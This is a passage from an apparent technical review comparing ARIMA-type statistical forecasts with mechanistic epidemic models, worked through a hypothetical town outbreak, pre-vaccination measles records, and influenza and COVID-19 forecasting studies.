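where $g_k$ is the share of transmission that happens $k$ days or weeks after infection. Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes*, note that one can read this as an autoregression with known coefficients. *On the derivation of the renewal equation from an age-dependent branching process* (2020) treats the $g_k$ as a fixed property of the pathogen, so that every change in transmission enters through $R_t$.

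The weight on the count $k$ periods ago is $R_t g_k$, so all the weights rise and fall together with $R_t$. Suppose half of transmission happens one week after infection, 30% after two weeks and 20% after three, and weekly infections rose from 1,000 to 1,100 to 1,200 over the last three weeks. The sum of these counts, weighted by $g_k$, is 1,130. If $R_t$ is 1.2, the weights are 0.6, 0.36 and 0.24, and there will be 1,356 infections next week. If people cut their contacts and $R_t$ falls to 0.8, the weights become 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16, and the same history leads to 904 infections.

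*Risk Estimate under a Time-Varying Autoregressive Model for Data-Driven Reproduction Number Estimation* (Pascal and Vaiter, 2024) places ordinary autoregressions and epidemic models with a time-varying reproduction number in one family. In an ordinary autoregression, the multiplier on the weighted sum of past values stays at 1 and the noise has constant variance. The weights need not add up to 1, so they can account for a constant reproduction number, but not one that changes.

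An autoregression with positive weights is stationary only if the weights add up to less than 1. In the renewal equation the weights add up to $R_t$, so a stationary model of this kind describes a disease with $R_t$ below 1. The previous section's AR(1), with a weight of 0.8 and a mean of 100, describes a disease in which each case infects 0.8 others and 20 cases a week arrive from elsewhere. It forecast a fall from 1,000 cases because an outbreak of that size shrinks when each case infects only 0.8 others.

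The renewal equation becomes the product at the start of this section when $R_t = R_0 S_t/N$ and each generation lasts exactly one week. *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* includes the susceptible fraction in the renewal equation in this way.

An ARIMA model keeps the same constant, weights on past values and errors, and error variance from the first observation in the fit to the last week of the forecast. But $R_t$ changes during an epidemic, which rescales every autoregressive weight if the model uses raw counts, or shifts the constant by the change in $\log R_t$ if it uses logged counts with one-week generations. The variance of the noise also changes, because it equals the expected count in the usual Poisson model of infection. The relationship between infections and reported cases changes too, and Bhatt and colleagues model it with a separate reporting rate that can vary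 over time.

### One outbreak and four forecasts

Suppose a disease with an $R_0$ of 2 and one generation a week is spreading in a town of 100,000 people. This week there were 5,000 new cases, 1.3 times last week's number, and 60,000 people are still susceptible. Next week each case will infect 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 others, which makes 6,000 new cases and leaves 54,000 people susceptible. The week after, each case will infect 1.08 others, and this number will keep falling as fewer people remain susceptible.

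| Weeks ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 6,000 | 6,480 | 6,159 | 5,095 | 834 |
| Last growth factor carried forward | 6,500 | 8,450 | 10,985 | 14,281 | 40,787 |
| Growth shrinking by 40% a week | 5,852 | 6,432 | 6,807 | 7,043 | 7,362 |
| Last value carried forward | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The three forecasts come from an ARIMA(0,2,0) on logs, an ARIMA(1,1,0) on logs with a weight of 0.6, and a random walk. (The true path slightly overstates the spread, because the simple product allows two people to infect the same third person. A formula in Bhatt and colleagues that prevents this gives about 5,710 cases in the first week instead of 6,000.)

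Carrying the growth factor forward gives nearly three times the true number of cases in week four. By week six, the predicted cases add up to more than the 60,000 people left to infect. To address this problem, *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* scales an ARIMA forecast down as its predicted cases accumulate. The scaled forecast is very accurate for two weeks but keeps rising after the epidemic has peaked.

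The flat forecast misses week four by only 95 cases because the epidemic happens to rise past 5,000, peak, and return to about the same level by then. At eight weeks the flat forecast is six times too high. The ranking also changes if the forecasts start four weeks earlier, when the town had about 1,325 new cases and a growth factor of 1.50. A flat forecast would then have given 1,325 for the current week and the growth forecast about 6,675, which is much closer to 5,000.

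The case counts give some indication of which forecast to use. Over the last five weeks there were about 1,325, 1,950, 2,793, 3,846 and 5,000 cases, so the weekly growth factor fell from 1.47 to 1.43, 1.38 and 1.30. If the forecaster assumes that it keeps falling by 0.077 a week, as it did most recently, the forecast peaks at about 7,500 cases in week three. The true peak is 6,480 in week two, so this forecast is reasonably close.

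But suppose a city of ten million, where nearly everyone is susceptible, has reported the same five numbers. Growth slowed there because people reduced their contacts, which have now settled at the new level. The growth factor will stay close to 1.3, and week four will bring about 14,200 cases. In the city, the growth forecast is almost exactly right and the extrapolated peak is badly wrong. An ARIMA model gives the same forecast for both outbreaks because the two series are identical. To choose between the growth forecast and the extrapolated peak, the forecaster needs to know how many people are still susceptible and why growth has slowed, and can't learn either from the counts alone.

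Bhatt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which incidence has been roughly constant. A traditional time-series method may forecast that it will stay constant, whereas a model that includes transmission forecasts a decline, because even a steady epidemic keeps reducing the number of susceptible people.

### Nonlinearity, missing drivers and structural breaks

An ARIMA forecast of an outbreak can go wrong in at least three ways, which have different remedies, but critics often call all of them "nonlinear."

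The town's outbreak is nonlinear. The growth factor falls from 1.3 to 0.83 within five weeks, even though neither people's behaviour nor the virus changes. If every past count were half as large, a linear rule without a constant would forecast half as many cases. In the town, halving the whole wave so far would leave more people susceptible, so next week would bring about 3,440 cases instead of 3,000, which is half the original 6,000.

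A model can also fail because it omits something that affects transmission, and making it nonlinear doesn't supply that information. Suppose the town closes its schools next week and this halves transmission, so there are 3,000 new cases instead of 6,000. Even with exactly the right number of susceptible people, the SIR equation still forecasts 6,000 unless its transmission rate is adjusted for the closure. A linear regression on logged counts can easily handle the change if it includes an indicator for school closures, which adds $\log 0.5$ to the constant.

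A structural break is a lasting change after which the relations estimated earlier no longer hold. The economists Clements and Hendry (2010) argue in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* that whether a break has occurred depends on the model as much as on the data. In their example, an autoregression's constant and weights all change on one date. A model with fixed weights has a break on that date. If the forecaster adds a variable that switches from 0 to 1 on that date and lets it alter every weight, the enlarged model's parameters never change. Likewise, an autoregression on the town's case counts would need new weights every few weeks, while the parameters of the time-series SIR model would stay the same.

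Not all breaks do equal damage. Clements and Hendry hold that the main cause of systematic forecast failure is a location shift, a change in the level around which a series moves. In an AR(1) with weight $\phi$, if the true mean moves from $\mu$ to $\mu^*$ and the forecaster keeps using the old one, the average one-step error after the series has settled is

$$(1-\phi)(\mu^* - \mu)$$

If a disease that used to average 100 cases a week now averages 1,000 and $\phi$ is 0.8, the forecasts are 180 cases too low on average until the forecaster re-estimates the mean. If instead $\phi$ drops from 0.8 to 0.5 while the mean stays at 100, the forecasts become less precise but remain right on average.

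*Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models* (Hendry, 2004) points out that forecasts made during the shift can even point in the wrong direction. When cases have reached 600 on the way up from 100 to 1,000, the old model forecasts a fall to 500 the following week, while the new process leads to a rise to 680 on average.

These results apply to whatever quantity the model assumes has a stable mean. For a model of log changes, that quantity is the growth rate, so a lockdown that cuts the weekly growth factor from 1.3 to 0.8 is a location shift, even though the case count has no obvious jump.

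The three failings are hard to tell apart in data. In *The value of robust statistical forecasts in the Covid-19 pandemic*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021) warn, when discussing unemployment, that shifts left out of a model can look like nonlinearity, so a flexible nonlinear model can fit the past well for the wrong reason. The same seems true of a COVID-19 series with several lockdowns in it. If a neural network beats ARIMA on such a series, that alone does not show that ARIMA failed because of nonlinearity.

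### What logarithms can and cannot fix

Exponential growth is linear on the log scale, and taking logs is a routine step in ARIMA modelling, so a linear model can represent this kind of growth. If the reproduction number $R_t$ is constant at $R$ and a generation lasts one week, weekly cases follow $\log y_t = \log R + \log y_{t-1}$, apart from noise. This is a random walk with drift, which an ARIMA(0,1,0) model with a constant, fitted to log cases, represents exactly.

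What remains is the change in the growth factor. In the simple epidemic model it falls each week by

$$R_0 \times \frac{\text{new cases that week}}{N}$$

In the town, this week's 5,000 cases lower the growth factor by 0.10. If there were only 50 cases a week, each week's cases would lower it by 0.001, and a forecaster could ignore depletion for a month. The objection is therefore largely right early in an outbreak, or whenever a small share of the population is infected each week, but it fails when a wave is moving through a large part of the population.

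The turning points of COVID-19 in spring 2020 came mainly from people staying at home. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) assumed that the infected share was small enough to leave the nonlinear depletion term out of their equation for susceptible people, and thought that this still held in most countries in July 2020. An ARIMA model that missed the turning points lacked an input for the change in behaviour, and a more nonlinear rule using the same case counts would probably have missed them too.

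### Differencing and refitting after a break

A second defence is that forecasters don't have to keep using last month's model. Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, explain that differencing helps because it turns a permanent shift in level into a single blip. Suppose a laboratory starts counting a second type of test and weekly cases rise permanently from 1,000 to 2,000. A random walk forecast is 1,000 too low in the first week and then right on average. After that first week, an AR(1) with a mean of 1,000 and a weight of 0.8 on the previous week's count forecasts 1,800 every week, which is 200 too low.

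Castle and colleagues saw this kind of recovery in March 2020. They forecast COVID-19 by averaging simple methods, including an autoregression and a damped growth rate. Their 6 March forecast of total deaths in Italy was far too low within two days, and deaths rose above its 80% range. The forecast made one day later followed a path similar to that of actual deaths. Over 51 forecasts for the United Kingdom between April and October 2020, their average error in total deaths a week ahead was 1.0%, against 1.1% for the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which used a modified epidemic model. Both errors are low partly because cumulative totals are easy to forecast in percentage terms.

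Refitting works less well when the growth rate keeps changing. If the forecaster in the town recalculates the growth factor every week, the next four one-week forecasts are too high by 500, 720, 840 and 759 cases, because each uses the latest growth factor and growth slows again by the following week. The errors are much smaller than those of the old four-week forecast, but they all have the same sign.

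Hendry finds that extra differencing, which helps a model adapt quickly, reduces the bias after a shift but increases the variance of the errors. If late reports lower this week's count in the town by 10%, from 5,000 to 4,500, the growth factor drops from 1.30 to 1.17 and the four-week growth forecast drops by 41%, from 14,281 to 8,433.

According to Hendry and Mizon, no method is robust to an unanticipated break after the forecast date. They distinguish this from a policy change the forecaster knows about. A purely statistical forecast would stay the same after the government announced a lockdown, which is plainly unreasonable. They suggest adding the effect predicted by a structural model to the statistical forecast. For an epidemic, someone could lower the growth in an ARIMA forecast by the estimated effect of the lockdown on transmission.

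Many mechanistic forecasts have the same limitation. Projecting cases with the renewal equation requires future values of $R_t$. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues, 2023) used two renewal models, the simpler of which projected cases from the reproduction number in the most recent window. For the town, whose last growth factor was 1.3, that procedure gives 14,281 cases in week four, the same as the growth forecast. The paper's SARIMA model used the weekly growth rate, calculated as log incidence minus its value seven days before, and was refitted on the latest two months of data. The two approaches thus extrapolate nearly the same quantity, so it is not very surprising that the statistical models were, on average, at least as accurate as the mechanistic ones over one and two weeks.

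### Mechanistic models also fail to date the peak

A model can represent the cause of a peak and still be of little use in predicting its date. Castro and colleagues showed this with an SIR model in which susceptible people enter confinement at a daily rate $q$ and leave it at a rate $p$. They fitted it to active cases in Spain from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model fit the past well, but its 95% range for the future ran from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially. Only 26% of the parameter values compatible with the data produced a peak from confinement. Active cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had also closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the conditions in the fit no longer applied.

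Their formula for the date of the peak, slightly rearranged, shows where the trouble comes from. Counting from the start of confinement,

$$t_{\max} = \frac{1}{p+q}\,\ln\frac{\beta\,(1-u)}{\gamma-\beta u}, \qquad u = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

where $\beta$ is the infection rate, $\gamma$ is the rate at which infected people recover or die, and $u$ is the share of susceptible people who are out of confinement in the long run. The peak exists only if the denominator is positive, and as the denominator approaches zero the date moves off to infinity. Take $\beta = 0.425$, $q = 0.062$ and $\gamma = 0.021$ per day, values that Castro and colleagues used in a simulation. If 0.2% of confined people return to circulation each day, the peak comes on day 62. If 0.3% return, it comes on day 87, and if 0.33% return, confinement never produces a peak. Nobody could have measured $p$ that precisely in March 2020.

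Better data would not have solved the problem. In *Predictability*, an earlier version of the article, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted the model to complete, noiseless data simulated from the model itself. Confinement would not control the simulated epidemic, but the fit to data from the growth phase alone still gave a 3% chance that it would. The range of possible paths was wide, and adding more data points did not always narrow it.

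The same uncertainty affects the town example, but less severely. The last growth factor of 1.3 determines the product of $R_0$ and the susceptible share, but not each separately. With an $R_0$ of 4 and 27,500 people still susceptible, cases would peak next week and fall to about 1,840 by week four. With an $R_0$ of 1.625 and 75,000 susceptible, cases would peak in week three and be about 6,170 in week four. The previous week's growth factors would have been 1.45 and 1.36, compared with 1.38 in the original example, and ordinary reporting noise could easily hide such differences. Even so, cases peak within three weeks in all three versions, but in none of the ARIMA forecasts in the table. If the outbreak is slowing because fewer people remain susceptible, a mechanistic model can predict its general course even if it gets the date of the peak wrong.

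Forecasters have often recognised turning points only afterwards. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted a growth curve in stages to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and could detect its three turning points 5 to 10 days after they happened. For Zika in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilised only when the data extended slightly past the turning point. The study also narrowed the estimates by assuming a date for the turning point, which probably came before May because local mosquito numbers drop to a low level from then. With the date fixed, the estimates converged as more data came in, and they came closer to the final result as the assumed date approached the real one.

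## What long disease records show about nonlinearity

Measles records from before vaccination offer a fairly clean test of whether allowing for nonlinearity improves forecasts. Nearly every child caught the disease once and was then immune for life, and health departments in Britain and the United States counted cases for decades. Researchers first ran such tests to settle an argument about whether measles epidemics are chaotic. In a chaotic system, a fixed rule produces irregular fluctuations without any randomness, because tiny differences in the starting point grow quickly.

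### Linear autoregressions against SEIR

In *The case for chaos in childhood epidemics* (1993), Tidd, Olsen and Schaffer forecast measles in several large cities with an SEIR model, which is the SIR model plus a group of people who are infected but not yet infectious. They compared it with three linear models: an ordinary autoregression, an autoregression whose output went through a nonlinear transformation, and a version of the second with a fixed annual pattern. The SEIR model was more accurate on data they had held back from the fitting, and they took this as evidence that a deterministic process underlay the epidemics.

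Ellner, Bailey and colleagues (1998), in *Noise and Nonlinearity in Measles Epidemics*, objected that the SEIR model differed from the models it outperformed in being both nonlinear and mechanistic, so the comparison could not show which difference mattered. No nonlinear statistical model had been included, and they called the linear model an unfair "straw man" because better statistical models were available.

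A linear model is the right one to test when judging ARIMA, and it performed worse. But none of the three linear models related each month's cases to those in the same month one or two years earlier, as a seasonal ARIMA model would. That could matter a lot for a disease that often peaks every second year.

### The rerun in five cities

Ellner and colleagues used monthly case reports from New York, Baltimore, Detroit, Milwaukee and London, ending before vaccination had a visible effect. They took logs, fitted each model to the first half of each series, and forecast the second half from 1 to 24 months ahead. They compared four models:

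- The SEIR model, which they used to simulate 200 years of epidemics. To make a forecast, they looked for simulated stretches that resembled the latest real data and averaged what came next.
- A neural network, a flexible curve-fitting method, which used past log counts and the time of year.
- A model from economics called SNP (for "seminonparametric"), which starts from a linear autoregression on 24 months of data and adds polynomial corrections based on the latest four.
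- A semi-mechanistic model, which tracks the number of susceptible people as the time-series SIR equations do, but uses a neural network to estimate how many new cases a given number of cases and susceptible people will produce.

They scored the forecasts with a prediction $r^2$:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared forecast error}}{\text{variance of the data}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1. Predicting the test-period average every month would score 0, so a negative score means the model did worse than that constant. *Noise and Nonlinearity in Epidemics* (Ellner, Bailey and colleagues, 1996), an earlier draft of the study, specifies that the variance is taken around the mean of the second half of the data. No forecaster could have known that mean in advance, so a slightly negative score is a less serious failure than it seems.

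| Model | Mean prediction $r^2$ | Cities where it was the most accurate on average |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-mechanistic | 0.61 | New York, Detroit, Milwaukee |
| Neural network | 0.53 | Baltimore |
| SNP | 0.52 | London |
| SEIR | 0.32 | None |

An $r^2$ of 0.61 means a typical error of about 62% of the standard deviation of log cases, and an $r^2$ of 0.32 means about 82%. The semi-mechanistic model beat SEIR in 89% of the combinations of city and forecast horizon, and the neural network in 71%.

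SEIR came last even though Ellner and colleagues made two choices that favored it. They used differential equations instead of Tidd and colleagues' random simulation, which made the forecasts substantially more accurate. For each city, they also reported only the results for the strength of seasonality that gave SEIR its best forecasts, which they could know only with hindsight.

The semi-mechanistic model had an advantage of its own. Its forecasts treated the number of children joining the susceptible population as known for the whole forecast period, and the researchers had estimated that number from case reports. If they used later reports in the estimate, some information about the future may have leaked into the forecasts. For this reason, I would not make much of the gap between 0.61 and 0.53.

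Ellner and colleagues did not rerun the linear models, which is the more serious gap for judging ARIMA. The two studies together suggest that linear autoregressions would have come last, but nobody measured by how much. The London result also leaves some doubt, because SNP, which won there, is built around a linear autoregression. Its score does not separate the contribution of the 24 monthly lags from that of the polynomial corrections.

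### Where the nonlinearity showed up

In an SEIR model, new infections depend on the product of infectious and susceptible people, which is almost a flat plane on the log scale. When Ellner and colleagues fitted their semi-mechanistic model to simulated SEIR data, they recovered slopes of 0.98 and 0.96. In the real data, the surface was still nearly straight for susceptible people but clearly curved for cases. When there were already many cases, each additional one led to fewer new infections than the product implies.

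They suggest this may happen because infected children cluster in some neighbourhoods while most susceptible children live in others, or because the most susceptible children catch measles early and leave a more resistant group behind. Either way, an autoregression on logged counts would need a smaller weight on last month's cases during a large epidemic than during a moderate one, but an ARIMA model uses the same weight for both.

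Even with its better contact equation, the semi-mechanistic model did not forecast peaks reliably. Ellner and colleagues used it to predict the height of each outbreak from the height of the one before. Its $r^2$ was 0.43 to 0.51 in New York, Baltimore and Detroit, but −0.11 in Milwaukee and −0.05 in London, where a constant forecast would have been more accurate. SEIR scored lower in all five cities, with an $r^2$ of −0.76 in Milwaukee.

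An earlier study, *Detecting nonlinearity and chaos in epidemic data* (Ellner, Gallant and Theiler, 1993), tested whether a linear process could have produced the data. It removed the average seasonal pattern from each series, generated artificial series with the same autocorrelations but no nonlinear structure, and compared the real and artificial series on several measures, such as whether a series looks different when run backwards. A linear process with normally distributed shocks looks the same in both directions.

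Ten of the 12 measles series differed significantly from the artificial ones on at least one measure, but only three of the ten series for other diseases did. If the paper's eight measures were independent, a linear series would have about a 34% chance of failing at least one test at the 5% level, so chance alone would produce roughly three failures in ten series, a much lower rate than measles showed. The nonlinearity that is clear in measles may therefore be too weak to detect in the records of other diseases, which would help explain why small ARIMA models fit many of them well.

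### A linear model with five years of lags

A later comparison put a linear model against the time-series SIR model, and the linear model did much better than the 1993 contest would suggest. Lau, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing and linking machine learning and semi-mechanistic models*, used LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. To forecast measles $k$ fortnights ahead, they fitted

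$$\log E(I_{t+k}) = \eta + \sum_{j=1}^{130} \psi_j \log I_{t-j+1} + \gamma \log \bar B$$

where $I_t$ is the number of cases in fortnight $t$, $\bar B$ is the average number of births, and the weights $\psi_j$ cover the past five years. This is an autoregression on logged counts, but it differs from a typical ARIMA model in three respects. It has far more lags, it has separate weights for each horizon, and Lau and colleagues fitted it to eight cities in England and Wales together.

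Lau and colleagues trained LASSO on data from 1944 to 1951 and forecast London's epidemics up to two years ahead. LASSO and the time-series SIR model were about equally accurate in the short to medium term, and both generally became less accurate from about 16 weeks ahead. But LASSO, a linear model, relied on data from the other seven cities to make up for its lack of biology. When they trained it on London alone, the time-series SIR model was clearly more accurate.

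The weights suggest that the linear rule did this by using its 130 lags to approximate the running total of past infections, which a short ARIMA model lacks. The weight on the latest fortnight was slightly below 1, close to the exponent on cases in the time-series SIR model. Most of the other weights within the past year were negative, so a large number of cases several months earlier lowered the forecast, much as it would have lowered the number of susceptible children. The weights two and three years back were positive, which fits the seasonal pattern.

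Lau and colleagues also derive the negative weights from the time-series SIR equations by assuming that past cases were few compared with past births. This is a poor approximation for measles, since nearly every child eventually caught it. If cases add up to 90% of births, the exact term is −2.3, while the approximation gives −0.9. The approximation still gives the correct sign, and they present the derivation only as a heuristic.

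London's epidemics switched from a one-year to a two-year cycle around 1950, when the postwar baby boom ended. LASSO reproduced the switch with weights estimated from 1944–46, and did about as well without the birth data. But each forecast also used the latest case counts, which already reflected the change in births, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

### Less regular epidemics

*Measles as a case study in nonlinear forecasting and chaos* reports that measles epidemics were more predictable in England and Wales, where they mostly came every two years, than in New York, where they came at a mix of one-, two- and three-year intervals. Dalziel (2016), in *Persistent Chaos of Measles Epidemics in the Prevaccination United States*, compared 80 cities in the United States and in England and Wales, and traced the irregular American cycles to a small difference in how long transmission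 stayed low in summer.

Lau and colleagues found signs that LASSO, a linear model, forecasts irregular, chaotic epidemics better than the time-series SIR model, although a linear model might be expected to do worst on them. They trained LASSO on data from several American cities from 1932 to 1940 and forecast New York up to 16 weeks ahead. LASSO seemed to follow both the size and the timing of outbreaks better, and results for other large American cities were similar. They say only that LASSO "may" be better, and its use of data from extra cities could account for the difference.

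After mass vaccination, London's outbreaks became small and irregular. For 1985–94, both models could forecast them in the short term but performed poorly beyond eight weeks.

Madden, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for endemic measles dynamics*, tested a nonlinear statistical model on a much larger scale. They forecast measles in 1,452 English and Welsh cities and towns with a neural network that also used cases in the ten nearest places and the seven largest cities. In big cities, the network was about as accurate as the time-series SIR model two to four weeks ahead and more accurate at longer horizons. In small towns, it was more accurate even at two weeks.

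This study can't show how much of the network's gain came from nonlinearity, because Madden and colleagues did not include a linear model with the same inputs. The network had data from neighbouring places, and the model it was compared with did not. Those data matter in small towns, where measles often died out until someone brought it back from a city. Madden and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the network the lowest error on the test data, which gave it an unfair advantage.

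### Limits that apply to every model

Some of the error in these forecasts probably does not come from the choice of model. Ellner and colleagues estimated whether a small disturbance to an epidemic would grow or shrink over the following 12 months. In every city, it would have grown about half the time and shrunk the other half. A chance event, such as a few extra infections, can therefore have a large effect in one year and almost none in another.

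Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, looked for such limits without fitting a forecasting model. They used permutation entropy, which measures how varied the ups and downs of a series are. In its simplest useful form, one takes every run of three consecutive values and records their order. There are six possible orders, such as steadily rising or highest in the middle. If $p_i$ is the share of runs with order $i$, the entropy and the predictability are

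$$H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln 6}, \qquad \chi = 1 - H$$

A series that rises every week shows only one of the six possible orders, so its predictability is 1. Pure noise shows all six equally often, so its predictability is 0. If 40% of runs rise, 40% fall, 10% form one kind of peak and 10% form one kind of trough, the predictability is 0.33.

Scarpino and Petri applied longer versions of this measure to weekly US data on nine diseases, including influenza, measles, dengue and whooping cough. Most of the diseases were fairly predictable over the length of a single outbreak, but predictability fell as the series became longer. If the process behind the data had a fixed structure, predictability should have stayed the same or risen. They conclude that the process changes over time, for instance as vaccination spreads or a disease reaches people with different patterns of contact.

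In Texas before vaccination, the entropy of the measles record, measured in one-year windows, varied between the level of random noise and that of a nearly regular cycle. Scarpino and Petri expect mechanistic models to forecast well in the regular periods and purely statistical models to do better in the noisy ones. They also warn that the model with the best average score over a long record may be the wrong one for a given stretch. This applies both to an ARIMA model with one set of weights for 30 years and to an SEIR model with one set of parameters.

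Vaccination is a useful check because its start date is known. Scarpino and Petri found that measles became less predictable after vaccination began and that the pattern of rises and falls changed across the United States. Trottier and colleagues concluded that mass vaccination had not changed the basic structure of their Canadian ARIMA models. The two findings are compatible because Trottier and colleagues used national totals for periods of about four weeks, which smooth out local irregularities, and because a model can keep the same form while its forecasts get worse.

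However, permutation entropy ignores the size of changes, so a series that goes 100, 101, 102 counts the same as one that goes 100, 200, 400. It therefore does not measure forecast error. An outbreak that has risen for ten weeks looks perfectly predictable by this measure, but the measure does not show when the outbreak will peak. So the finding that single outbreaks are predictable is only weak evidence that their turning points can be forecast.

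### From measles to a new pathogen

Few diseases are as well understood as measles. The SEIR model in *Long-term dynamics of measles in London* reproduced nearly a century of epidemics in a simulation of 4,877 weeks from a single starting point. The simulation shows how much of the pattern follows from births, school terms and immunity, but it was not a real forecast because its parameters came from the historical record. Even for measles, this regularity depends on population size. In *Dynamics of Measles Epidemics*, a companion to the paper of the same title by Bjørnstad and colleagues, Grenfell, Bjørnstad and Finkenstädt (2002) found that epidemics became less regular in towns below roughly 300,000 to 500,000 people, where chance plays a larger part and the virus repeatedly dies out.

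A new pathogen has no earlier cycles from which to estimate weights. LASSO needed five years of case counts as input for each forecast, and the models in the five-city comparison had many years of monthly data. Pooling data from several places might help sooner, as it did for LASSO, but only if some of those places are further along in their outbreaks than others.

In a large city with regular measles epidemics, the number of susceptible people stays close enough to its average for a straight line to describe its effect. In the first wave of a new disease, nearly everyone may be susceptible at the start and only half the population a few months later. Linear weights that work for small changes around an average may fail over such a wide range, and measles records from cities where the disease was already established can't be used to test whether they do.

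These records also cannot show what happens when people change their behaviour in response to an outbreak, as they did in spring 2020. Contacts among schoolchildren followed much the same calendar every year, so a model fitted to earlier years could capture their effect.

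## Retrospective comparisons on influenza and COVID-19

ARIMA has performed very unevenly in retrospective comparisons on recent epidemics. In the six studies below (five on influenza or COVID-19 and one on mpox), an ARIMA model or a plain autoregression ranked anywhere from first among more than twenty models to last by a wide margin.

### Influenza forecasts with and without search data

The best result comes from Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Near-term forecasts of influenza-like illness*. They forecast the percentage of US outpatient visits for influenza-like illness (a fever with a cough or sore throat). For the whole country and its ten health regions, they made 4,983 forecasts per method at two to four weeks ahead, over five seasons from 2012/13 to 2016/17. Every week they refitted the ARIMA model to the logarithms of all percentages since October 2010, with software choosing new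 orders. They used only figures the CDC had published by the time of each refit.

The latest published rate is always about a week old, so Kandula and Shaman used Google searches to estimate the rate for the following week. They gave ARIMA this estimate, called a nowcast, as if it were one more observation, so a forecast "two weeks ahead" was only one step beyond the model's last input. The one-week forecast was just the nowcast and did not use ARIMA.

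ARIMA with nowcasts scored higher than all 21 models in the FluSight Network, a collaboration that collected forecasts for past seasons in a common format. It also beat all 29 entries in the CDC's 2016/17 forecasting challenge. Both comparisons used the log score, based on the probability a model assigned to values within half a percentage point of the observed rate. ARIMA's average score of −0.82 at two to four weeks means that it typically assigned a probability of 44% to that range.

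The nowcasts account for part of this success. When Kandula and Shaman removed them, the typical probability their models gave the correct outcome fell by 14% overall, and ARIMA dropped to tenth place against the network's models. But at least six of the nine models ahead of it used nowcasts, so at most three beat it without them. In the original comparison, some of the network's models used the same nowcasts as ARIMA, and ARIMA beat all of those even at four weeks ahead.

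Without nowcasts, ARIMA did at least as well as any of the 29 entries in the 2016/17 challenge. The comparison somewhat favors ARIMA, because the contestants submitted their forecasts live, whereas Kandula and Shaman designed their models after the season was over. ARIMA also had its smallest average error that season, 18% of the observed rate, compared with 30% in 2012/13.

In the same study, Kandula and Shaman tested the complaint about linearity fairly directly by also fitting a small neural network, which predicts from past values as an autoregression does but can model nonlinear relationships. Its average error was 22%, compared with 23% for ARIMA, a difference that was not statistically significant. The network gave the best forecast of the three methods more often than ARIMA did, but it also made some very bad ones and was less accurate than ARIMA in 2016/17. So at two to four weeks,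 allowing nonlinearity improved forecasts little when the model used only past influenza rates. This fits the earlier finding that nonlinearity is hard to detect in the records of most diseases other than measles.

The third method removed the average seasonal pattern before fitting ARIMA and had a larger average error, 26%. Influenza doesn't peak in the same week every year, which may be why subtracting a typical season didn't help.

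### An influenza study in which ARIMA came last

Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts*, reported the opposite result. They forecast influenza cases one week ahead in the same ten regions during the 2013–14 season. ARIMA's average error was 77% of the observed count, compared with 21% to 39% for six other methods.

The six methods were configurations of a single SEIR model, so ARIMA was compared with only one kind of model. Tabataba and colleagues were presenting software for evaluating forecasts and included ARIMA to illustrate how to sort methods into classes by percentage error, so the comparison was not a serious test of ARIMA.

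An error of 77% at one week is far too large to be typical of ARIMA. Repeating last week's count produces an error that large only if cases more than quadruple or fall by more than 40% in a week. Influenza cases don't change that fast for a whole season, and a few unusual weeks can't explain the error, because the study's median error was as high as its average. The model must have done much worse than a random walk, which is itself an ARIMA(0,1,0). In Kandula and Shaman, ARIMA's error for the same season was 25% at two to four weeks. They used nowcasts and predicted rates instead of counts, but those differences hardly explain an error a third as large at a longer horizon.

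The main text doesn't give the model's orders, its training data or whether the researchers took logs, so the cause remains uncertain. It seems unlikely that the model was stuck at a low off-season average, because it would then have forecast too few cases nearly every week. Tabataba and colleagues report a symmetric error, which divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the outcome. If every forecast had been too low, this error would have been at least 1.25, but it was 0.74, so the model must have overshot in many weeks. A seasonal model that repeated an earlier winter at the wrong size or date could do this, as could one that extrapolated growth too strongly. The result shows how badly a particular ARIMA model can fail, but it is very weak evidence about the best the method can do.

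### Forecasts around a peak

A SARIMA model forecast COVID-19 cases about as well as two renewal models, EpiEstim and EpiNow2. Banholzer and colleagues compared the models' forecasts, made every Sunday for the year from 15 March 2020, in Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York. They also included Prophet, a program that fits a trend whose slope can change, and a Gaussian process, which assumes that days close together have similar values. The Gaussian process was the most accurate in all six states, Prophet was the least accurate overall, and SARIMA and the renewal models came in between. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the difference between the Gaussian process and SARIMA was not statistically significant.

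The averages hide how the models performed at Arizona's peak in January 2021. The peak fell outside the 95% range of SARIMA's one-week-ahead forecast. In forecasts made two weeks ahead, most of the models, including mechanistic ones, overestimated the peak and did not predict the decline. The growth forecast in the earlier town example erred in the same way, because it carried the last growth factor forward while the epidemic was slowing.

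The Gaussian process anticipated peaks and declines sooner than the others did, and a form of mean reversion probably helped it. In the version that Banholzer and colleagues selected, the correlation between two short-term deviations from the trend is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\text{days apart})^2}{2 \times 7^2}\right)$$

which is 0.61 for deviations one week apart and 0.14 for deviations two weeks apart. A recent surge therefore fades from the forecast within about two weeks. Critics hold this kind of behaviour against ARIMA, but here it belonged to the model with the best scores. It had a cost, since the Gaussian process tended to underestimate cases overall.

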